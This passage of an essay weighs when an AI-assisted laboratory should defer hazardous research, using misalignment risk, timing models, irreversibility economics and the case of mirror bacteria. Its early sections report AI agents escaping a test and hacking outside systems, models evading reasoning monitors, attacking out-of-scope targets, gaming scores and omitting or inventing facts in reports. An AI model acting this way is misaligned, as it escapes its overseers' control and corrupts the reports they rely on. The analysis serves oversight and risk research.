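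Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a problem closer to the oversight of very capable systems. They reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. Together, the two projects make it plausible that some alignment research will become much faster and cheaper. They are weaker evidence of such gains in research on faults that nobody can yet measure.

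### Better behaved and harder to monitor

The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face showed how far short existing oversight could fall. Bensinger (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test, hacked into Hugging Face's systems and tried to cover their tracks. Engadget added that the agents had been sharing information about security flaws on a message board they had improvised inside an internal software repository. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Meta had reported similar incidents. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, so even testing a dangerous system carries misalignment risk.

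Oversight did help after the incident. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, said the work would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). OpenAI also used the incident to design a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, never did.

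OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks. It also reports that the new model is harder to monitor. The model has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It could sometimes evade monitoring when testers instructed it to.

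GPT-6 Astra is much better than earlier models at changing its written reasoning as instructed. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an OpenAI-led study in which 13 earlier models did this in only 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of cases. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that on similar tasks, for reasoning of a certain length, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent. These figures measure an ability to follow instructions, and a model that can disguise its reasoning may have no inclination to do so. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The findings still make written reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour, because a misaligned model with this ability could use it to evade monitoring.

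Outside testing also complicates the claim that GPT-6 Astra stays within its limits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested the model in simulated cybersecurity environments with no access to real systems. Financial Express reports that it completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often recognized the limits of the task in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway. It did so much less often when researchers said explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds. OpenAI's test of overstepping showed a large improvement while the institute's showed a large deterioration, so a laboratory that had seen only one of them would have badly misjudged the trend.

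OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The tests evidently found a problem in time to affect the decision, as good oversight should. But the problem appeared in the successor to a model OpenAI had called its most aligned. Shelving a release also does not remove the risk from internal use. Speaking about unreleased models generally, an Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that withholding a model while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe", according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026).

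In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The newer model showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. Mowshowitz thinks the similar scores are a sign that alignment is getting worse, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. He accepts that monitors that observe both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

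OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, reports that models that often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of tests, since one would expect the opposite from models that behave well only when tested. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests helped to rank models, but they were less reliable for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

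The choice of developer may currently affect misalignment risk more than the choice of when to do the research. The AI security company Gray Swan measured how often models pursued a high score instead of doing the assigned task. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* gives a rate of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for two of Anthropic's models, but 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from only 25 test scenarios, and this kind of cheating is far less serious than a catastrophe. Still, a laboratory that waited a year and then chose a worse model could easily increase its risk.

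Outside oversight of the companies has also grown. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. AISI warned British policymakers that monitoring was advancing too slowly compared with the models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Novara Media, citing Axios, wrote that at least 24 sources had said researchers could not control the most advanced models. These claims are hard to check, but the sources may know about models that outsiders have not tested.

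### Waiting with the same model or for a stronger one

Misalignment risk per use is roughly the chance that a system attempts something catastrophic multiplied by the chance that the attempt gets past oversight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system makes such an attempt in 2 per cent of uses and oversight misses one attempt in five. The risk is then 0.4 per cent per use. If its successor makes half as many attempts but hides them well enough that oversight misses two in five, the two changes cancel out and the risk is still 0.4 per cent.

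Misalignment risk will fall as models become more capable only if oversight improves faster than the models become harder to oversee, and nothing guarantees that it will. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment."

Misalignment risk is much more likely to fall with better oversight if the laboratory keeps the same model. The model's abilities stay roughly constant while researchers develop better monitors, study its internal states and learn from its past failures. In its December post, OpenAI observes that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Tests built to fool newer models should therefore be even more convincing to an older one.

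The imaginary laboratory might therefore keep its current model for the rewrite and use next year's monitoring tools on it. That would probably reduce the risk from the rewrite, provided that the staff do not also give the model wider access. If they waited two years to run the search on a far more capable model, they would have the oversight available by then, but the model could do more damage and might be better at hiding its intentions. They would need evidence that oversight had caught up with that model, because the delay alone would not show it.

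### When the system reports on its own work

Poor oversight affects the quality of research as well as the risk of sabotage. If the staff cannot trust the system, its findings may be wrong or incomplete, and checking them may take months. Running a search early is therefore less beneficial than it appears. The search may still produce hazardous findings, as it could with an honest and competent system. A false finding would be useless to an attacker, but the laboratory cannot count on the hazardous findings being the false ones.

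*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even if no system sabotages it. Much of the work is hard to define and supervise, so both people and AI agents may overlook the same systematic errors. The results could look convincing and leave developers falsely confident that the next system is safe. This is worse than an obvious failure, because developers who know they have no solution can hold back the next system.

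Current models sometimes give incomplete or false reports. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Engadget describes an OpenAI model that could not find earnings figures for a California county, so it invented them and attributed them to a legitimate source. The staff might catch an invented figure by looking up the source, but an omission is harder to catch because nothing in the report shows that something is missing.

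This matters especially for hazard assessments. If the biological search produces thousands of candidate mechanisms, the staff will be tempted to ask the system which ones are dangerous. A misaligned system could label a dangerous mechanism harmless or leave it out of the report, and an unreliable one could do the same by mistake. Asking a second model may not help much if it has similar training and makes the same errors. Experts can check the assessment by examining the mechanism and repeating the key experiments, but then more people will know about the mechanism and how to use it.

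## When waiting lowers the total risk

The imaginary laboratory's staff still have to choose a date for each job. If they put numbers on the risks, they can look for the date with the lowest total expected harm. The simple rule below illustrates this with invented numbers, because nobody has measured the real ones.

### A rule for choosing the date

If the laboratory does a job t years from now, it faces up to three costs:

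- m(t), the misalignment risk of using the AI system at that date
- the standing hazard of any finding, which is h(s) in year s, added up over every year from t onward
- b for each year that people go without the benefits

All three are in units of one catastrophe. Setting b at 0.2 per cent means that people would accept a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe to have the result a year sooner. If a catastrophe means ten million deaths, a year of the result is worth as much as saving 20,000 lives, which is a lot for one search. The total cost is

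C(t) = m(t) + ∫ₜ^∞ h(s) ds + bt

Waiting slightly longer avoids standing hazard at the rate h(t), changes the misalignment risk at the rate m′(t), and costs b. The gains and losses balance when

h(t) − m′(t) = b

While misalignment risk is falling, m′(t) is negative, so −m′(t) is the yearly fall. The laboratory should wait as long as the hazard it avoids this year plus the fall in misalignment risk exceeds the benefit it gives up. This rule works only if the gains from waiting shrink over time. If they grew, solving the same equation would give the worst date.

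Suppose that misalignment risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every two years, that the standing hazard starts at 0.5 per cent a year and halves every three years, and that b is 0.2 per cent a year for both jobs. The rewrite leaves no standing hazard, so the only gain from waiting is the fall in misalignment risk. That fall starts at about 0.35 percentage points a year and slows to 0.2, the same as b, after about 1.6 years, which is the best time to do the rewrite. Waiting until then lowers the total risk only slightly, from 1 per cent to 0.89 per cent.

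Delaying the search initially lowers the total risk by about 0.85 percentage points per year of delay, because it also avoids the standing hazard. This reduction falls to 0.2 percentage points per year after about 5.3 years.

| Years before the search | Misalignment risk | Lifetime standing hazard | Benefit forgone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 2.16% | 0.00% | 3.16% |
| 1.6 | 0.57% | 1.50% | 0.32% | 2.39% |
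| 5.3 | 0.16% | 0.64% | 1.06% | 1.86% |
| 8 | 0.06% | 0.34% | 1.60% | 2.00% |

The lifetime hazard falls from about 2.2 to 0.6 per cent because the laboratory avoids the years when defences are weakest. The exact date is not very important, since the hazard for any date between four and seven years from now is at most 0.07 percentage points higher than for the best date.

The assumptions matter much more. If the benefit is worth 0.4 per cent a year, the laboratory should do the rewrite immediately and the search after 2.7 years. If the benefit is 0.2 per cent again but the search is only a tenth as hazardous, the best delay for the search is 2.1 years, barely longer than for the rewrite. Long delays therefore make sense only for unusually dangerous searches.

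Misalignment risk may not fall, since stronger models can be harder to oversee. If it stays at 1 per cent, waiting does not lower the risk of the rewrite, and the laboratory should do it now. The search should still wait about four years. The same delay applies to the search if the laboratory keeps using the same model for other work and postponing one job avoids no misalignment risk. In both cases, the result is close to what proponents of deferral recommend, and neither case requires progress on alignment.

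The rule assumes that the laboratory will eventually run the search. After 5.3 years the search still carries a risk of about 0.8 per cent, so the result would have to stay useful for about four more years to justify that risk.

### Now or never

Leaving misalignment aside, a standing hazard that stays constant forever never makes five years the best delay. The laboratory should either run the search today or never run it. Suppose the hazard is 0.5 per cent a year. Postponing the search by a year avoids 0.5 percentage points of risk and adds 0.2. The same is true every year after that, so the laboratory should never run the search. If the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, each year of waiting adds more risk than it avoids, so the laboratory should run the search today.

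A finding is equally irreversible whether it is made now or later. Irreversibility may therefore be a strong enough reason for a permanent ban, or too weak a reason for any restriction, but it can support a postponement only if something also improves during the wait.

In 1972, the economists Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti found a similar pattern when they analysed a disputed plan to develop a scenic canyon on the Snake River in the north-western United States. Saphores and Carr describe the result in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*. If the benefits of preserving the canyon grew over time relative to those of developing it, the best choice was to develop it now or never, because waiting could only weaken the case for building. Deferral relies on the opposite trend, in which the search becomes more acceptable each year.

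When misalignment risk is falling, a constant hazard delays the best date. A hazard of 0.1 per cent a year cancels half of the yearly benefit of 0.2 per cent, so the laboratory loses less by waiting for better oversight, and the best date moves from 1.6 to 3.6 years.

The effect of waiting on total risk also depends heavily on when defences start to improve. The table assumes that they improve whether or not anybody has made the discovery. Screening of DNA orders might improve this way, because it can block many kinds of misuse at once. But nobody can design a vaccine against a specific mechanism before learning of that mechanism.

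Suppose all the defences are of the second sort. The hazard then starts at 0.5 per cent in the year of the discovery, whenever that is, and halves every three years, so the lifetime hazard is 2.2 per cent whether the laboratory runs the search today or in 2040. Waiting reduces only the misalignment risk, so the best delay for the search returns to 1.6 years, the same as for the rewrite.

In an intermediate case, waiting halves the initial hazard every six years, and the hazard still halves every three years once the finding exists. The best delay is about 5.0 years, almost the same as in the table, but the lifetime hazard falls only to 1.2 per cent. A laboratory that was too optimistic about defences could choose nearly the right delay and still badly overestimate how much waiting lowers the risk.

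Defences also need people to work on them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. Only safety research builds protection. In the numerical scenario, the last and most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as a regulator allows, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. With all the company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

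The figures in that scenario are based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and concern loss of control over AI, not the misuse of a discovery. But the imaginary laboratory's three-year halving time has the same weakness. If no one pays for screening or vaccines during the delay, h will not fall, and the laboratory will again have to choose between doing the research now and never doing it.

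In Gan's model, deferring a discovery also has an advantage over pausing AI development. A pause avoids the danger of moving to a stronger AI model, but the existing one stays in use and poses a risk each month. A discovery that nobody has made poses no ongoing risk while the laboratory waits.

### Waiting for an answer

So far we have assumed that the staff know how dangerous the result would be. In practice, they may not know whether it would be dangerous at all, and waiting may help them find out. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) treats reducing a harm and learning whether it exists as separate advantages of going slowly.

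To isolate the value of finding out whether a result is dangerous, suppose there are only two periods. The result is worth 10 for each period people have it. There is an 8 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case producing it causes harm of 150, whichever period the laboratory produces it in. Defences do not improve between periods.

Running the search now is worth 10 + 10 − 0.08 × 150 = 8. Suppose the staff will learn before the second period whether the result is dangerous. If they wait, they lose the first 10, but they run the search only if it is safe. Waiting is worth 0.92 × 10 = 9.2, so they should wait.

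If they learn nothing by waiting, they face the same 8 per cent chance in the second period with only one period of benefit left. Running the search then would be worth 10 − 12 = −2, so they would never run it, and waiting is worth nothing. They should therefore run it now. The research and the danger are the same in both cases, so waiting is the better choice only when it brings new information.

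This is an example of the *irreversibility effect*, in which the prospect of learning more tends to favour the choice that keeps options open. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea for land development in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. A developer who builds on a natural area cannot restore it after learning how much it was worth, whereas one who preserves it can still build later. A decision-maker who ignores what they may learn will therefore undervalue preservation.

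*Quasi-option value* is the extra value of delaying an irreversible act when information will arrive during the delay. As Traeger explains in *What's the Option?* (2013), it is the value of waiting with the prospect of learning minus the value of waiting without it. In the example, it is 9.2 − 0 = 9.2. It is easy to confuse with the advantage of waiting over acting, which is only 9.2 − 8 = 1.2. Financial economists use a different measure, the Dixit–Pindyck option value, which here is also 1.2.

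The confusion matters because quasi-option value can be large even when the right decision is to act now. If the chance of danger is 5 per cent instead of 8, acting now is worth 12.5. Waiting is worth 9.5 with the answer and 2.5 without it, so the quasi-option value is 7, but the laboratory should still run the search immediately. With these benefits and costs, waiting for the answer is better only if the chance of danger is above about 7.1 per cent.

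Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, cleared up a similar confusion in an exchange with the economist A. M. Freeman. They quote Arrow and Fisher's own statement that an action's irreversibility "does not mean that it should not be undertaken." An analyst who has compared the choices correctly, allowing for what people may learn, has already counted quasi-option value, so it is not a separate benefit to add at the end.

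The assessment made during the delay must also be accurate enough. Suppose it misses some dangerous results but never raises a false alarm. Each time it misses one, the laboratory runs a search that results in a loss of 150. With an 8 per cent chance of danger, waiting is better than acting now only if the assessment catches more than about 89 per cent of dangerous results. False alarms would raise that threshold, because each would make the laboratory give up a safe and useful result.

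### When only the research gives the answer

In Arrow and Fisher's setting, information arrives whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann call this *independent learning*. In *dependent learning*, people learn only by acting. If the staff can discover whether a mechanism is dangerous only by finding the mechanism, their learning is dependent. They would learn nothing by waiting, so the irreversibility effect gives them no reason to defer the work, and the need to learn may even be a reason to start.

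Fisher and Hanemann accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but they ask whether development is the only way to learn, and how much development that takes. In their example, a company may have to drill exploratory wells off the coast of California to find out how much oil is there, but biologists can study the environmental damage without any drilling. They argue that uncertainty in development decisions is more often about environmental costs, which people can investigate separately, so independent learning is often the better assumption.

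If a small amount of development is enough to reveal the answer, a pilot can be better than either full development or none in the first period. Suppose doing a tenth of the development in the first period reveals the answer and does at most a tenth of the harm. In the two-period example, the pilot is worth about 9.1, nearly as much as getting the answer for free. For example, a developer might learn a great deal from a few exploratory wells while leaving most of the coast untouched.

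Discoveries are harder to divide. The laboratory can search only a tenth of its data and still find the whole of a dangerous mechanism. If the staff then share it, as researchers normally do, the full harm of 150 may follow. A pilot certain to reveal the answer in this way would be worth 1 + 10 − 12 = −1, which is worse than never starting.

The pilot might be safer if the staff ran the search in secret, assessed the result during the first period, and published it in the second only if it was harmless. This plan is worth 9.2 − 12q, where q is the chance that a dangerous result leaks before it stops being dangerous. At a leak rate of 5 per cent a year, the plan is worth about 8.0 if the hazard lasts two years, slightly more than releasing the result at once. If the hazard lasts thirty years, the plan's value falls slightly below zero.

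Learning about the mechanism in the biological search is mostly dependent learning, and nobody knows exactly what the search will find. But the staff can learn something about the odds without knowing the mechanism. They can study what earlier searches of similar data produced and ask outside specialists which kinds of result would be easy to misuse. They can also test whether security and screening have improved without running the search. The case for waiting therefore depends on how much the staff can learn without finding the mechanism they are worried about.

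### Choices of degree

Arrow, Fisher and Henry established the irreversibility effect for all-or-nothing choices and for choices whose benefits are proportional to the amount of development. Many real decisions fit neither case. For example, a laboratory director might have to choose how many searches to run this year, and the twentieth might be worth much less than the first.

*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) describes a condition, given by the economist Larry Epstein in 1980, that determines how the prospect of better information affects such a choice. Suppose someone chooses an amount today, learns something, and then makes the best choice available tomorrow. The value that a slightly larger amount today adds to tomorrow's result depends on what the person believes by then. Better information favours a smaller amount today if that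 added value is a concave function of those beliefs, and a larger amount if it is convex. Epstein used examples to argue that the irreversibility effect does not hold whenever the benefits in one period depend on a choice from an earlier period.

In one example, a firm must buy its machinery before it learns the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy less machinery if workers can easily replace machines, and more if they cannot. Epstein took this reversal as a failure of the irreversibility effect.

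Narain and colleagues reply that he misidentified the flexible choice. A small stock of machinery lets the firm vary its output more if workers can easily replace machines, and a large stock does if they can't. In both cases, the prospect of learning pushes the firm towards the more flexible stock, as the irreversibility effect predicts. They also argue that two conditions that economists later presented as necessary for the effect are only sufficient, so the effect can hold without them.

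They accept two exceptions to the irreversibility effect. The first is a benefit function with a shape economists seldom assume. The second is a person who saves for the future but strongly prefers steady consumption in every period. Such a person may save less when they expect to learn about future returns, even though saving more would leave more options open. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds a broader test, under which the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as people keep more options open.

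A decision about a single search is close to all-or-nothing, so Epstein's complications are not the main problem for deferral. The exception about steady consumption may still matter when later benefits are poor substitutes for present ones. For example, a drug that arrives after an epidemic does little for the people who needed it earlier.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Saphores and Carr study a government that must decide when to pay for a permanent cut in pollution. Long-lived pollution does lasting damage, but money spent on equipment cannot be recovered. They find that these two irreversibilities oppose each other when uncertainty about the stock of pollution is small, so there is no simple irreversibility effect. When the uncertainty is large enough, the government should cut emissions immediately. A laboratory that defers research keeps its own options open, but patients may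 die during the delay, and no later discovery can reverse those deaths.

### Gradual adoption and learning by doing

Economists have applied these ideas to AI and reached very different conclusions about speed. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology with faster growth. If the technology turns out to have widespread harmful uses, an event they call a disaster, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back.

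In their example, people initially put the chance of an eventual disaster at 20 per cent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers their estimate, to about 8 per cent after 20 years and about 3 per cent after 40. The best policy is to let sectors adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher.

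One reason for a better technology to spread more slowly is that a disaster does more damage when the technology is more powerful. Another is that when output grows quickly, most of the value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of it.

Acemoglu and Lensman also show that private firms generally adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Similarly, under the timing rule, the imaginary laboratory would run the search after 2.1 years instead of 5.3 if it counted only a tenth of the standing hazard, because most victims would be strangers. Acemoglu and Lensman consider one possible remedy, a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-damage sectors adopt freely and bars the others until a set date. Deferral applies much the same idea to research tasks, but the tasks wait until a condition is met instead of a set date.

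Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the assumption that people learn merely as time passes. In his main model, they discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. This favours fast adoption if they can abandon the technology once they find harm. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, along with a harm of 5 in each if the technology is dangerous. At a 25 per cent chance of danger, the first period brings an average loss of 0.25. But people then know whether the technology is dangerous and continue only if it is safe, so the second period brings an average gain of 0.75. Trying the technology is therefore worthwhile.

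When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that learning by doing makes optimists more cautious and can make pessimists bolder. With the same benefit and harm and no discounting, someone who puts the chance of danger at 15 per cent would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, but would start at about 71 per cent adoption if they could learn by doing. Someone who puts the chance at 21 per cent would not adopt at all without learning, but with it would start at about 47 per cent and expand if no harm appeared. If people can learn in a laboratory instead, irreversibility again favours delay for optimists, and pessimists have no extra reason to start.

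The two papers differ more in an assumption than in their logic. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, which might make it worth experimenting in a few sectors. Which assumption is right depends on the harm in question. Gans has in mind job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which regulators can often notice on a small scale and respond to. With a hazardous discovery, the first unmistakable sign of misuse might be a catastrophe. In Gans's model, society can also limit its exposure by adopting only part of a technology, but publishing a method in one journal makes it available to everyone.

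Acemoglu and Lensman's account of learning does not fit hazardous discoveries very well either. In their model, a year without a disaster is reassuring because one could have happened even without wide adoption. But nobody can misuse a mechanism that nobody has found, so twenty years without a disaster before the search are almost no evidence of what it will find. Such years after publication are somewhat better evidence, but misuse may become practical only with cheaper equipment or automated laboratories. Outside information, such as expert assessments or tests of new defences, can still make waiting worthwhile when an act is irreversible, as they argue.

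Koh and Sanguanmoo model both learning by doing and learning by waiting, including cases in which people need both. Some side effects, for instance, become visible only after a technology has been in use for long enough. They find that a regulator who does not know how a company learns, or how much it cares about harm to others, can get the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit. This is a cap on how fast the company may scale up the technology, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator also has reason to stick to this policy later. The result still holds if people can reduce the harms over time, even if this is harder once the technology is in large-scale use.

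A speed limit suits a programme of many searches better than a single search, which can produce the whole hazard at once. The laboratory could start in well-understood areas, check how often searches there turn up something dangerous, and move towards riskier areas as its experience and the defences improve. That experience would be useful only to the extent that the early searches resemble the postponed ones.

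## Telling hazardous research tasks apart in advance

A laboratory that plans to run safe searches first and postpone dangerous ones must sort them using only the proposals, before it knows what any search will find. Staff can ask what field the work is in, how directly someone could use a finding for harm, how few resources that would take, how rare the insight would be, and whether anyone could defend against the harm. These questions are worth asking, but each one sometimes leads staff to misjudge a search.

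### What the staff can check

A task's field is the easiest thing to check. A search for new viral mechanisms deserves more suspicion than a search for new theorems. But most biology is harmless, and a laboratory that postponed all of it would postpone nearly every new drug. Fields that sound harmless, such as mathematics, also include some hazardous tasks. Encryption relies on mathematics, and in July 2026 Anthropic used Claude to find cryptographic weaknesses. Willison (2026) reports that the company spent $100,000 on the work and told the model to look for "genuinely hard findings".

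A finding is more direct when fewer steps separate it from the harm. A complete weapon design is more direct than a fact about how cells respond to infection. The mousepox experiment would have passed a check for directness, because its proposal was about controlling mice. Later advances can also reduce the number of steps after the research is over, so an assessment of directness may be out of date within a few years. A guide to information hazards by the charity incubator Nonlinear includes a category for information that becomes dangerous only after such advances.

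A finding that only a large state could exploit is less worrying than one that a small group could use in a rented room. However, the staff have to guess how expensive a method will be to use before anyone has found it, just as nobody in 1933 knew how hard an atomic bomb would be to build. The method may also become cheaper to use later.

The guide uses "counterfactual rarity" to mean how few other people already have the information or soon will. It depends on how much specialized knowledge the insight requires, how counterintuitive it is, and how strong the incentives are to look for it. If many people already know something, postponing the research achieves little, and controls on materials or equipment make more sense. But experts tend to overestimate what others know. A step that a virologist finds obvious might never occur to a typical criminal, who could still learn it from a paper.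 AI makes rarity harder to judge, because an insight that no human team would reach for ten years may be available to anyone who asks the same model the same question.

The staff can also ask whether anyone could defend against misuse of the finding, but people often can't tell until they know what they are defending against. If the staff treat every unclear case as undefendable, they will defer a lot of harmless work.

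### Difficult mathematics

A task can produce a lot of new knowledge without producing hazardous knowledge. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model as a collection called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. The Next Web reported that the collection included a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

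Neither result seems to give anyone a way to hurt people. A rule that deferred every discovery-heavy task would have held back all 722 manuscripts, with almost no gain in safety.

Some mathematics needs a closer look. In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten AI-generated results on problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists lattice cryptography, which some newer encryption relies on, among the fields in which GPT-6 Astra produced new results. Such work may strengthen encryption as easily as weaken it. A sensible rule would require a closer look only at the few topics on which security depends and let all other mathematics go ahead.

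### Foreseeing a danger without foreseeing the discovery

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge. Anyone who could say in detail what a search will find would not need to run it. If he is right, sorting searches in advance by what they will find looks hopeless. The mousepox finding, which surprised the people who made it, seems to support him.

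But people can sometimes foresee the general form of a danger. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a way to do it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would cause more reactions and the chain could release an enormous amount of energy. His 1934 patent application mentioned explosions, and in 1936 he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

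Szilard did not know which element to use. He suspected beryllium and later indium, but neither worked. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of its nuclei, but thought it had made new, heavier elements. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, following up this work in Berlin, found barium in their samples, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. That same month Szilard, who had given up, told the Admiralty that there was no longer any need to maintain the patent.

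Leo Szilard learned about fission in January 1939 and saw at once that uranium might be the element he had been looking for, one that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He asked other physicists to keep secret their measurements of the neutrons released when uranium splits, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published theirs that spring.

Szilard described the danger correctly five years before anyone knew about fission, which is good evidence that foresight is possible. But his prediction would have been little help in choosing which experiments to defer. A rule against research on chain reactions would have stopped his fruitless work on beryllium and indium and allowed the uranium experiments, which were meant to make and study heavier elements. Banning all neutron experiments would have stopped the uranium work, along with a large part of nuclear physics and the research that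 gave doctors many of their radioactive tracers.

### Mirror bacteria

Research on mirror bacteria is easier to recognize as hazardous in advance because its goal is also the dangerous result. Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands, and living things mostly use only one of each. Scientists have long wondered whether they could build a bacterium entirely from the opposite forms.

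*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that some scientists warned about mirror life as early as 1992, but funders continued to treat it as an interesting challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave a group of researchers a grant to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Ireland puts the grant at $4 million, while Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts it at $3 million. In the same year Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity research, which included the risks of mirror life, according to Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

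In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror life in *Science*. Two of them, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had hoped to help create it and now argued against doing so. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain that immune systems, predators and the viruses that infect bacteria all depend on recognizing molecules by their shape. A mirror bacterium might escape most of them and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. It would find fewer nutrients than an ordinary bacterium, but enough nutrients are identical to their mirror images for it to grow in many environments.

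Most of the 38 had been sceptical at first. They examined possible defences, including mirror-image antibiotics, and concluded that nobody could deploy them widely enough to protect the world's ecosystems. A laboratory could make a mirror bacterium dependent on artificial nutrients, but someone else could later remove that safeguard. The expected benefits were small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that nobody create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence shows it would be safe. Ireland reports that they do not believe anyone is now trying to create one.

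The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria expected the ability to create one to be at least a decade away and to require large investments, so a laboratory is unlikely to stumble on one as Hahn and Strassmann stumbled on fission. Mirror life is the best case so far of scientists identifying a hazardous project early and abandoning it. But nobody has confirmed the danger, and people may remember only the warnings that seem wise. Asimov Press notes that the technical report behind the scientists' article uses the words "may" and "possible" hundreds of times. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington said that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well.

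### Whether restrictions would stop useful chemistry

The chemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, is the main critic of early restrictions. Zhu (2025) agrees that nobody should create organisms that endanger health or the environment, but thinks halting current research would be premature. His group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, and is still years from success. A bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of such components, and scientists have not characterized all of them. Zhu adds that some sugars on a bacterium's surface have less uniform handedness than proteins do, so the immune system might respond to a mirror bacterium more strongly than feared.

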